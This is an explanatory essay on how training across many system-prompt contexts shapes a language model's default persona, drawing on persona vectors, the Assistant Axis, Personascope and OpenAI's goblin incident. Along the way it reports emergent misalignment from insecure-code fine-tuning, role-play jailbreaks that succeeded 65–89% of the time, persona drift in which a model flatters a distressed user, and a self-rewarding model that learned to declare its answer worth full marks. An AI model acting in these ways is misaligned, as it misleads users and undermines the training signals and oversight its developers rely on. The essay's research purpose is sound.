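# Does training on many conditioning contexts change a language model's underlying persona?

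## What it means to train a model on many contexts

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the software formats the conversation as a transcript, and the model generates the assistant's lines. Those lines depend on everything earlier in the transcript, including text the user never sees, such as instructions from the company deploying the model. Different instructions can make the same model respond as a bank clerk or as a pirate in a game.

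A *conditioning context* is text that comes before the user's request and affects the reply. The most common kind is the *system prompt*, written by the company deploying the model. A model's *default persona* is the character it shows without any such context, generally that of a polite and well-informed helper. A *local persona* is the character it shows under one particular context. Developers fine-tune models on many kinds of context, and there are decent arguments that this variety could either weaken or strengthen the default persona. It might weaken it by producing a model that can play any part but has little character when nobody assigns one. It might also strengthen it, because habits that appear in every context are not tied to any particular one.

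### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model adjusts its parameters to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums. To predict well, it has to learn more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Over a whole corpus, it learns to write as many different characters.

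A pretrained model can already act as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which researchers prompted a model with fourteen sample conversations featuring a helpful assistant and let it continue the transcript. The samples made helpful replies the most likely continuation without changing the model's parameters.

*Fine-tuning*, also called post-training, changes the model's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests with worked answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grade can come from a program that checks whether code works. It can also come from a reward model, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains is a separate network that learns to predict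 human preferences from thousands of ranked comparisons.

Context plays different roles in reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts the model actually makes. A system prompt that calls for jokes makes jokes common among those attempts, so the scorer has jokes to reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer fixes the reply in advance, and the context is only the text that accompanies it during training.

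A prompt on its own affects only the conversation it appears in. Fine-tuning a model with a prompt in place changes the model's parameters, which affect every later conversation, with or without that prompt. The interesting question is how much of the new behaviour appears when the prompt is removed.

### Four training designs

"Training on many contexts" can refer to several very different procedures. The table shows four ways a developer could train a model to admit when it is unsure of an answer, with invented examples.

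| Design | Text before the request in training | Reply that training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed context | Always "You are a helpful assistant" | Admits uncertainty |
| Many contexts, common target | A tutor, a pirate, a museum guide and so on | Admits uncertainty in every role |
| Many contexts, differing targets | The same roles, each with its own instructions | The tutor admits uncertainty, the pirate boasts, the guide keeps to a script |
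| Context distillation | A teacher model sees a page of advice on admitting uncertainty; the student model sees only the request | The student reproduces the teacher's reply |

The number of contexts separates only the top row from the two below it. Training with a common target and training with differing targets can use the same thousand system prompts and still push the model in different directions, because the first rewards it for disregarding the role on some point and the second rewards it for following the role. Context distillation trains the student without any contexts, however many the teacher is given, so it trains the default persona directly. If the teacher's contexts contradict one another, the student is trained on conflicting answers to the same request, with nothing in its input to distinguish them, and can learn only a mixture.

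Contexts can also differ in wording while meaning nearly the same thing, like a thousand paraphrases of "answer briefly". Post-training often mixes these designs, which is one reason why we can rarely tell from a finished product's behaviour which of them produced it.

### Two predictions about the default

The argument for a looser default applies when training targets differ between contexts. If every example rewards the behaviour its own context calls for, following the context is rewarded across the whole set, while no single manner is. Training should therefore increase *steerability*, meaning how readily a model changes its behaviour to suit its context, while the manner it shows without a context gets little practice. A more worrying version of the argument covers values as well as tone. A model that takes its tone from the system prompt might also take its honesty from there. That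 claim needs separate evidence, because training can vary tone across contexts while rewarding honesty in all of them.

There is reason to expect a more coherent default persona when a model is trained towards the same behavior in every context. If it is trained to admit uncertainty as a tutor, a pirate and a guide, no feature of the context predicts whether it should do so. A single change that applies everywhere fits all the data, and making the habit depend on the pirate role would not improve the fit.

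Results from OpenAI appear to support coherence. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations that combine fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with twelve domains, such as law, education and medicine. These conversations vary the situation more than the system prompt. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with them, then compared the resulting model with one trained on the ordinary mixture alone, using the same computing budget. The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was also harder to steer towards harm with a prompt, but could still be steered towards beneficial behaviour.

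A firmer default would look much like that, but variety may not have produced it. In a further run, Jagadeesh and colleagues drew the special 5% from health conversations only, and that model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, so one domain was enough for considerable transfer. Neither comparison varies the number of domains while holding the amount of special data constant, so the gains may come more from what the training rewarded than from how many settings it covered.

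Both predictions can also come true in one model, for different aspects of its behaviour, and developers aim for this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points" for cases where nobody has stated a preference. It lets context shift style implicitly, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness or objectivity. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guiding document for its own model, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) similarly want Claude to be more playful in casual talk and more precise in technical work, while keeping the same character and values. Asking only whether the default changed is therefore too coarse, because a model's tone may come to vary more with context while its priorities become more fixed.

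### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose an explanation for why the effects of training might carry over from one context to another. In their view, the pretrained model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the resulting model behaves. They present this idea as a synthesis of earlier work by others.

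In the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude, or manipulative. Each later training example, an input *x* with an output *y*, is evidence about these hypotheses. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and the others lose it. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of a hypothesis *h* is proportional to its old weight times the probability of *y* given *x* and *h*. After training, the model still has a distribution over personas, which the context at run time narrows further.

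An example with invented numbers shows how much the context affects this calculation. Suppose the assistant initially has a 1% probability of being malicious and a 99% probability of being well-meaning. A malicious assistant inserts a security hole into ordinary code half the time, and a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. After one training example with such a hole, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to about 34%, and after two it rises to about 96%. Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, and either kind of assistant would comply 90% of the time. The same code is then no evidence of which kind the assistant is, so the probability that it is malicious stays at 1%.

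Fine-tuning on insecure code can lead a model to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues report that this broad effect disappears when the training request explicitly asks for insecure code. They compare training without that request to praising a child for bullying, and training with it to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. Asking for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less afterwards is called *inoculation prompting*.

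Marks and colleagues do not go through the four designs, but their rule yields a prediction for each:

- With one fixed context, the outcome turns on whether the context accounts for the reply. Under a bland prompt the reply counts as evidence about the Assistant and the default should move. Under a prompt that requests the behaviour, it should move much less.
- With many contexts and a common target, unrelated contexts cannot account for the behaviour, which leaves the Assistant's character as the likeliest explanation. The default should become more coherent in that respect. A thousand paraphrases of an explicit request would not have this effect, since every one of them still explains the reply.
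- With differing targets, the evidence favours a character who does as the context asks. That could be a steady person who is good at adapting, or a performer with few commitments. The data may fit both equally well, and then the choice falls to whatever pretraining made more probable.
- In context distillation the student has no context that could explain the reply away, so the default should shift directly.

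Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in all contexts, so their account leaves room for a loose default. They are also unsure how complete the account is, and consider that post-training might build a simple "router", a mechanism that chooses which persona to enact. Training with differing targets seems a likely place for a router to form, since it rewards choosing the right persona.

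One of their observations suggests that the Assistant's traits also affect what the model writes in the user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem, which the model tends to prefer, and a plan for poisoning a city's water, which it strongly disfavors. The message stopped before the result, and the model had to complete it. It wrote "heads", the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the underlying pretrained model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. Post-training had therefore changed how the model writes the user's words, even though it concentrates on the assistant's.

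Other evidence fits the persona account less well. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. An arbitrary prompt does not excuse the behaviour, so on the persona account, training should still have counted as evidence about the model's character. A simpler mechanism, which Riché and Warncke call *conditionalization*, can explain the result. The prompt was present whenever the model learned the trait, so the model came to associate the trait with the prompt. By contrast, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that only prompts whose meaning suits the trait are effective, as the persona account would predict, though the paper also allows that a model may end up showing the trait only when a trigger is present. The two mechanisms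 are compatible, and a single training prompt can set off both.

### A toy model with a shared part and local parts

The simple arithmetic below illustrates the roles of numbers and agreement. It is not a finding about any real network.

Suppose the strength of some behaviour under context *c* is *a* + b_c, where *a* is shared by all contexts and b_c is specific to *c*. All terms start at zero. Training pushes the sum towards 1, and each example moves *a* and the b_c for its own context by the same amount, because both have the same step size.

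When a model trains on K contexts with a common target and updates after seeing each of them once, every update gives the shared term *a* K pushes, one from each context, and gives each local term b_c one push. Each b_c therefore equals *a*/K throughout training. Training stops when *a* + *a*/K = 1, which gives *a* = K/(K+1). A context absent from training has a local term of zero, so its score is *a*.

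In the toy model, training on one context carries half of the learned behaviour over to an unseen context. Training on nine carries over 90%, and training on ninety-nine carries over 99%, so nearly all the gain comes from the first nine. When the contexts share a common target, the toy model supports the coherent default, although nothing in it represents character.

Whether the contexts agree affects the shared term more than how many there are. Suppose there are four contexts, each with a target of +1 (show the behaviour) or −1 (show its opposite). The first step, averaged over the contexts and measured in units of the step size, moves the shared term by 1 if all four agree, by 0.5 if three oppose one, and by 0 if they split evenly. By the end of training, the shared term is 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in these three cases, and the local terms make up the difference. In the three-to-one case, the dissenting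 context needs a local term of −1.4 to overcome the opposing shared term. In the even split, the model meets the target in every training context, but its behaviour in an unseen context does not change.

In these terms, context distillation is training under a single, empty context. The default reaches the full score, and any other context gets half that score. If three of four hidden teacher contexts prompt the behaviour (scored 1) and one prompts its opposite (scored −1), the student's default is the average, 0.5.

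Several of the toy model's assumptions fail in practice. Its terms start at zero, whereas a prompt that requests a behaviour produces some of it before training begins. If the prompt in a single training context already produces 0.8 of the behaviour, only 0.2 remains to learn, and the shared term learns 0.1 instead of 0.5. *Inoculation Prompting* proposes much the same explanation for its results, which is that the prompt narrows the gap between what the model already does and what the training data shows, and so reduces the pressure to change in general. The formula also depends on how the optimiser works. An optimiser that moved every term by the same amount at each update, regardless of how many contexts affected that term, would leave the shared term at one half for any K.

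The toy model also has no term for reading a context and following it. It stores a separate correction for each role, so it cannot represent a language model that learns from a thousand system prompts how to follow a new one. That is the skill that training with differing targets is most likely to build, and the toy model's least reliable result is that an even split teaches a model nothing about how to act in an unseen context.

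*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that an unsafe persona spread more steeply beyond its training domain when researchers fine-tuned only a few consecutive layers early in the network than when they fine-tuned only a few deep ones. The same data can therefore produce more or less transfer depending on which parameters are trained.

The toy model's largest omission is the degree of similarity between contexts. It treats two contexts as either identical or unrelated, while real contexts vary in how close they are to each other and to the default. For example, "You are a helpful assistant" is close to an empty prompt, and instructions to talk like a pirate are far from it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found across 120 fine-tuned models that behaviour learned nearer the default tended to spread more widely. The formula also counts nine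 rewordings of one prompt as nine contexts, though the network may treat them as fewer.

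## How a default persona is measured

In the toy model, each behaviour had one score per context. A real default persona needs more than one score, because training can change it in at least three ways. Suppose a judge rates how boastful each reply is, from 0 to 100. The *location* of the default is the average rating with no system prompt. The model's *range* is how far adding a context moves that average. The *consistency* of the default is how closely the ratings without a context agree across different questions and across repeated answers to the same question. Repeated answers differ because the software picks each word partly at random.

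The ratings below are invented, and both models have the same location.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings without a context, three questions | 19, 20, 21 | 5, 20, 35 |
| Average without a context | 20 | 20 |
| Average when told to play a boastful pirate | 90 | 40 |

Model A is more steerable than Model B and also has a more consistent default persona. A model can score high on both because steerability is measured when the context specifies a different persona, and the consistency of the default is measured when it doesn't.

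A firm default should also stay the same in contexts that don't ask for a change. If Model A boasted whenever a user sounded upset, its default would be loose, even if its ratings without context agreed closely. Researchers therefore need to measure range separately in contexts that request a different character and in contexts that don't.

Training can also change a model's default persona without changing its range of personas, or the reverse. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of fine-tuning on harmful data. The Assistant might become a darker character while the model's other characters stay intact, or those other characters might blur together, so that a persona prompt affects the replies less. The paper argues that emergent misalignment involves both effects, and tests this by giving models questionnaires to answer while playing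 various personas. Testing only the default persona would miss the second effect.

### Persona vectors

Ratings like these depend on what a model writes, either about itself or when choosing between options, as in the revealed-preference tests of some character-training research. Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of thousands of these numbers for every word fragment, and we can treat that list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A *persona vector* is a direction in that space that corresponds to a character trait.

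Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes it in these steps:

1. The researcher names a trait and describes it briefly, for example sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement.
2. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it.
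3. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt. For each answer, software averages the activations at a chosen layer over all the word fragments in the answer.
4. The researcher averages these results within each group and subtracts the "suppressed" average from the "brought out" average. The difference is the persona vector, *v*.

Subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as the language and the subject of the questions. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the sycophantic answers average (5, 2) and the suppressed answers average (1, 2), so *v* is (4, 0). If the model's default answers average (2, 7), the default lies a quarter of the way along *v* from the suppressed group to the sycophantic one. If fine-tuning moves it to (3, 9), it is halfway there. The change in the second number doesn't affect this measurement, because *v* has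 no component in that direction.

To check that the direction affects behaviour, researchers *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the vector, α*v*, to its activations at every step while it writes. In Lambert's example of a vector for "evil", the advice gets slightly less ethical at α = 0.5, the model suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and it writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. But *PERSONA* (2026) found that traits conflicting with safety training, such as self-interest, were very hard to shift, even with large coefficients.

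Researchers can also use persona vectors to predict a trait before the model writes anything. According to Lambert, the position of the activations along the vector at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. A researcher can therefore compare a model's position under an empty prompt with its position under a hundred different system prompts.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used steering vectors to map 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as "natural" if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and gained at most 10 points from steering. A trait that started below 70 and gained at least 10 points was "steerable", and the rest were "intractable". All nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The models differed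 more on 19 general traits of style and personality. Qwen had 16 steerable and 3 natural traits, while gpt-oss had 7 steerable, 7 natural and 4 intractable, with evil excluded from its count.

Zeng and colleagues only steered traits upwards, so their test does not show whether a "natural" trait is hard to reduce. The scale also limits how much a high trait can rise, since one that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points.

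The evil trait is missing for gpt-oss because the model refused to write any answers as an evil character, which left one side of the subtraction empty. Zeng and colleagues then took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model, which produced the evil behaviour. A model can therefore refuse a role when prompted and still have a usable internal direction for it, so prompts alone may underestimate its range.

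These directions form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from unfinished versions of the Apertus model and added them to the finished chat model. The versions compared had read up to 10.6 trillion tokens, but an "evil" vector from the one that had read 420 billion still raised the chat model's score for that trait by about 44 points. Post-training therefore probably does more to set where the default persona lies along these directions than to create them.

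### Does movement along a vector mean that the character changed?

The method builds its vectors from prompted characters. Using them on a fine-tuned model assumes that a model made sycophantic by training shifts in the same direction as one made sycophantic by a prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, credit Chen and colleagues with showing that persona vectors can detect the behavioural shifts that fine-tuning causes. Lambert describes how developers can apply this in training, either by screening individual examples for their likely effect on a trait or by adding the vector during training, which puts less pressure on the model to shift in that direction. Both approaches concern the content of the training data, and neither compares training on a few contexts with training on many.

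Some vectors track their traits much better than others. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) checked vector readings against another model's judgments of the same replies. Given one contemptuous reply and one without contempt, the "impolite" vector ranked them correctly 98% of the time. The "sycophantic" vector scored only 57% at distinguishing replies that pushed back on the user from those that did not, where guessing would score 50%. If the "sycophantic" reading doesn't change after training, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has not become more sycophantic.

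The measured shift also depends on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on either insecure or secure code. When they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, insecure code moved the models about 8 units along a direction for a misaligned persona, and secure code moved them less than half a unit. When they updated all the parameters, the chat-tuned models moved slightly in the opposite direction on both kinds of code. A comparison of one context with many could therefore give different results under the two methods, even with identical data.

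Some movement also seems to come with fine-tuning in general. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of a pretrained Qwen3 model, each towards a different trait, and measured how far their activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. A single shared direction accounted for about half the length of each shift, and even copies trained towards opposite traits did not move in opposite directions. Some of the shared shift may come from turning a pretrained text predictor into something that answers questions. A researcher who sees a default persona move after training on many contexts therefore needs a control model, fine-tuned on neutral examples, to know how much of that movement comes from fine-tuning in general.

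Two models may also have learned the target behaviour to different degrees. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* plots how often models show a persona inside the training domain against how often they show it elsewhere. It uses a *probit* scale, which converts percentages into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that going from 16% to 50% is the same distance as going from 50% to 84%. The results fall roughly on a straight line, which is the same for Qwen and Llama models of various sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along the line. So if a model trained on many contexts has a less altered default, the first thing to check is whether it learned the behaviour less well. A model that falls off the line would be more interesting, because how well it learned the behaviour would probably not explain the difference.

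### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures one trait. Lu and colleagues wanted to map whole characters and locate the default persona among them. They used three open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model then discarded responses in which the tested model had not taken on the role.

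For each role, the researchers averaged the activations of the remaining responses at a middle layer. They averaged responses that fully adopted the role separately from those that only partly did, which gave each model between 377 and 463 role vectors. They then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

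Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance across roles. That is very few for a space with thousands of dimensions, but this is variance between averages, and averaging cancels out most of the detail of individual replies. Across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of this persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects subject matter and sentence structure.

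The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and analysts, reviewers and consultants at the other. To locate the default, Lu and colleagues took each model's responses to the same questions with no system prompt or with a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, the default was 0.03 from one end of the first component. It was less extreme on the next nine components, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

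The *Assistant Axis* is the average default activation minus the average activation across fully adopted roles. It points in much the same direction as the first component.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran responses from the chat version of Gemma through its base model, the version before post-training, and found almost identical components. This shows that the base model represents the same differences between characters in text it is given, though not that it would write those characters unprompted. In a second test, which comes closer to showing what base models write themselves, researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and steered them towards the assistant end of the axis while they continued the text. The continuations described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose.

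When the researchers steered chat models away from the assistant end of the axis, models that would normally answer as an AI giving legal or economic advice began inventing names, birthplaces and careers. Steering them toward it made them more resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in this test told the model to play someone who would comply with harmful requests, and without steering they succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. The same requests without a persona succeeded at most 4.5% of the time, so by that measure the models' default personas were safe but easy to change.

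The models also moved away from the assistant end without being asked to. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with no system prompt for the model under test. The tested model stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but moved steadily away when the simulated user talked through emotional problems or pressed it about its own awareness. The researchers call this *persona drift*. In one such conversation, Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

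In the study's regression, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. This suggests that the model's position depends largely on the latest message. Lambert instead describes drift as building up turn by turn, which would imply that the default wears away. Drift can be gradual because the user's messages change gradually. In one example, a few requests for practical explanations brought a role-playing Qwen back to the assistant range.

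A model's distance from the assistant end of the axis is an imperfect guide to its values. Distance correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model gave a harmful answer on the next turn. But the "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far away, and the demon was more harmful. The axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, but gives little information about which other character it has adopted.

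Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models to a region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it". They did not train any models, so they did not vary the number of training contexts, and the loose tether could come from too much variety in training, too little, or something else. They suggest that future work track how training data moves a model along the dimensions of persona space. Persona space could also give a rough measure of how far a training context is from the default persona.

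Measuring a fine-tuned model's position on the Assistant Axis requires choosing which model processes the text, because fine-tuning changes both the replies and the network that processes them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* separates these effects by running every fine-tuned model's replies through the original model. Measured this way, one fine-tuned model had moved 0.06 standard deviations away from the assistant end of the axis, and variants of another had moved about 0.5. The paper warns that any claim about a model staying near the Assistant Axis must specify which model processed the text.

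### How deep does an adopted persona go?

Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models such as GPT-4.1, so they have to rely on the models' behaviour. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim et al., 2026) uses 30 test items to produce two scores from 0 to 1. *Adoption depth* measures whether the model says it is the character and keeps saying so when asked to step out of the role. *Value drift* measures how far the persona shifts the model's answers towards harm, mostly on requests and dilemmas where values matter. The paper uses four methods to make GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

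| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that ties the persona to formatting tags, tested with the tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Short system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. The first refused to help when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, and the other three gave advice. Asking a model who it is therefore reveals little about its values. A system prompt that gave only the name, with no instruction to answer in character, produced a depth of 0.85 and a value drift of just 0.18.

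Surprisingly, a persona set by two sentences of instruction held up better under pressure than a fine-tuned one. A commenter on the post was sceptical, citing research in which fine-tuned characters resisted adversarial prompts much better than prompted ones. The commenter also wondered whether larger models are just better at following system prompts. Lambert, too, reports that fine-tuning on personality data is more robust than prompting. Berczi and colleagues repeated the test with reworded prompts and a second judge, and the result held. But rewording the prompt that sets up the persona doesn't test how well the persona resists attack once it is in place, and their five ways of applying pressure may be milder than the attacks the commenter had in mind.

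The ranking matters less for the default persona than it seems, because the score of 0.99 describes a local persona and the 0.72 describes a new default. The tagged version is an example of conditionalization. Its depth was 0.59 with the tags and close to zero without them, so the fine-tuning taught the model a character but barely changed its default.

Models also differed in how readily they took on a role. When a system prompt asked them to play Voldemort, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training is a likely reason. That would fit the idea that training can strengthen a default persona, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show it. Such training would also make a model somewhat less steerable, since Claude took on the role less fully even though the prompt explicitly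 requested it.

Value drift measures only movement towards harm. A model playing Marie Curie adopted the role deeply and scored near zero, and it would have done so even if the role had changed its priorities in some harmless way. Question wording also had a large effect. One item measured whether the tag-trained model still described itself in the persona's terms when asked to step out of character. The rate was 0.80 with a leading question and zero with an open one. Berczi and colleagues use the open versions for their headline scores.

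### Why one training run is not enough

The error bars in *Personascope* reflect how much results vary between test prompts, but not how much they vary between training runs, which can be a lot. Training involves random choices, such as which words the model samples, and a number called the *seed* determines these choices. Two runs with the same data but different seeds produce different models.

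In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about its own nature, AI risk and moral dilemmas. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers and rated each from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and those ratings were the reward. In half the runs, Zhong added a statement to the rating request that the model could use this chance to shape itself. In the other half, the request was only for a score. Zhong ran each version with 30 seeds.

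All 60 runs started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, but they produced models with noticeably different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings. One became a Party loyalist, another said it loved the universe, and another learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. Each finished model was largely consistent across questions, so consistency was often high within a run even though the persona's location varied widely between runs. Someone who had trained only one of these models and questioned it thoroughly would have found a coherent character and might well have attributed it to the training data.

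Zhong calls this a toy project, and the design probably exaggerates the effect of the seed. When a model sets its own reward, a slight early preference can reinforce itself, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains every run towards the same target. Many of the trained models also answered yes to almost any question, which makes their claims to be conscious hard to interpret.

Results varied less between runs in other experiments. In *What am I, if not an AI?*, a researcher rewarded two models for not identifying as AI, without specifying what they should be instead. Most runs of Mistral 7B converged on the same persona, a Catholic American woman, while the personas from Llama 3.1 8B varied more. In the insecure-code experiments with LoRA, the shift was about 8 units and varied by only about 1 across five seeds. The seed's effect depends on the model and the reward, so researchers have to measure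 it in each experiment.

Suppose default sycophancy scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs with identical data but different random seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 7 points (5 times the square root of 2). If a model trained on a thousand contexts scored 6 points lower than a model trained on one, the difference in seeds could easily explain the gap. With ten runs for each number of contexts, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages drops to about 2.2 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same 6-point gap.

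## How ChatGPT's Nerdy personality changed its other responses

From late 2025, ChatGPT used goblins and gremlins in its metaphors increasingly often, even with users who had never asked it to be playful. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traces the habit to the training of an optional personality called Nerdy. The incident shows that behaviour rewarded under one conditioning context can appear without that context in a commercial product.

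ChatGPT users can choose a preset personality. When GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, there were seven besides the default: professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, cynical and nerdy. In the Nerdy system prompt, OpenAI described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The passages OpenAI published from the prompt don't mention goblins.

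These presets are meant to affect only style. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote at the launch, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, that the model has the same capabilities under all of them. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* adds that the safety rules stay the same. The goblins were also a stylistic habit, so their spread is not evidence that a change in honesty or in attitudes to harm would spread the same way.

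### Tracing the habit to a reward

After the GPT-5.1 launch, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

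According to SD Times' *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities*, GPT-5.1 also added the Professional, Candid and Quirky personalities, revised several older ones and left Nerdy unchanged apart from its name. Mentions of goblins became more common at the same time as the number of personalities grew, but the model itself had changed too. OpenAI's account doesn't compare it with a model trained on fewer personalities, so we can't tell from this incident whether having more of them made the default persona less or more stable.

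The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. This doesn't show that training caused the difference, because the Nerdy prompt itself asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about goblins more than other users do.

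OpenAI audited the training rewards with Codex, its coding agent, which compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that goblins turned up more often in easy tasks. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward, since the outputs with goblins may have been more playful throughout. The effect on the model could be much the same either way, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring output more likely, including its incidental words. The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was in each.

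### Mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins in other responses. To test whether the habit was spreading from Nerdy responses to others, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

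Goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt and still occur at very different rates. Suppose that, before training, the model mentions goblins in 80 of every 10,000 responses with the prompt and in 1 of every 10,000 without it. If both rates quadruple, they reach 320 and 4. The difference between them grows from 79 to 316, but the ratio stays at 80 to 1. The habit has become more specific to the Nerdy prompt if we measure by the difference, but has spread completely if we measure by the relative increase.

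With these invented rates and ChatGPT's actual mix of traffic, Nerdy would produce about 67% of all goblin mentions both before and after training. One personality can therefore account for most of the mentions even if the effect of training transfers fully to the others.

A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the word's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. Adding about 1.4 to the score for "goblin" makes the word roughly four times as likely wherever it is rare. The relative rises might therefore match because training raised that score by the same amount with and without the prompt.

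In the toy model's terms, nearly all of the learning would then have gone into the shared part, whereas training on a single context puts only half of it there. If that half split applied to these scores, a fourfold rise without the Nerdy prompt would mean a sixteenfold rise with it. OpenAI observed nearly equal rises, which suggests considerably more transfer.

ChatGPT's production traffic looks quite different. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart of how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and haverin's *OpenAI's Goblins* adds the figure for the Professional personality. The last column of the table converts each percentage into a multiple.

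| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
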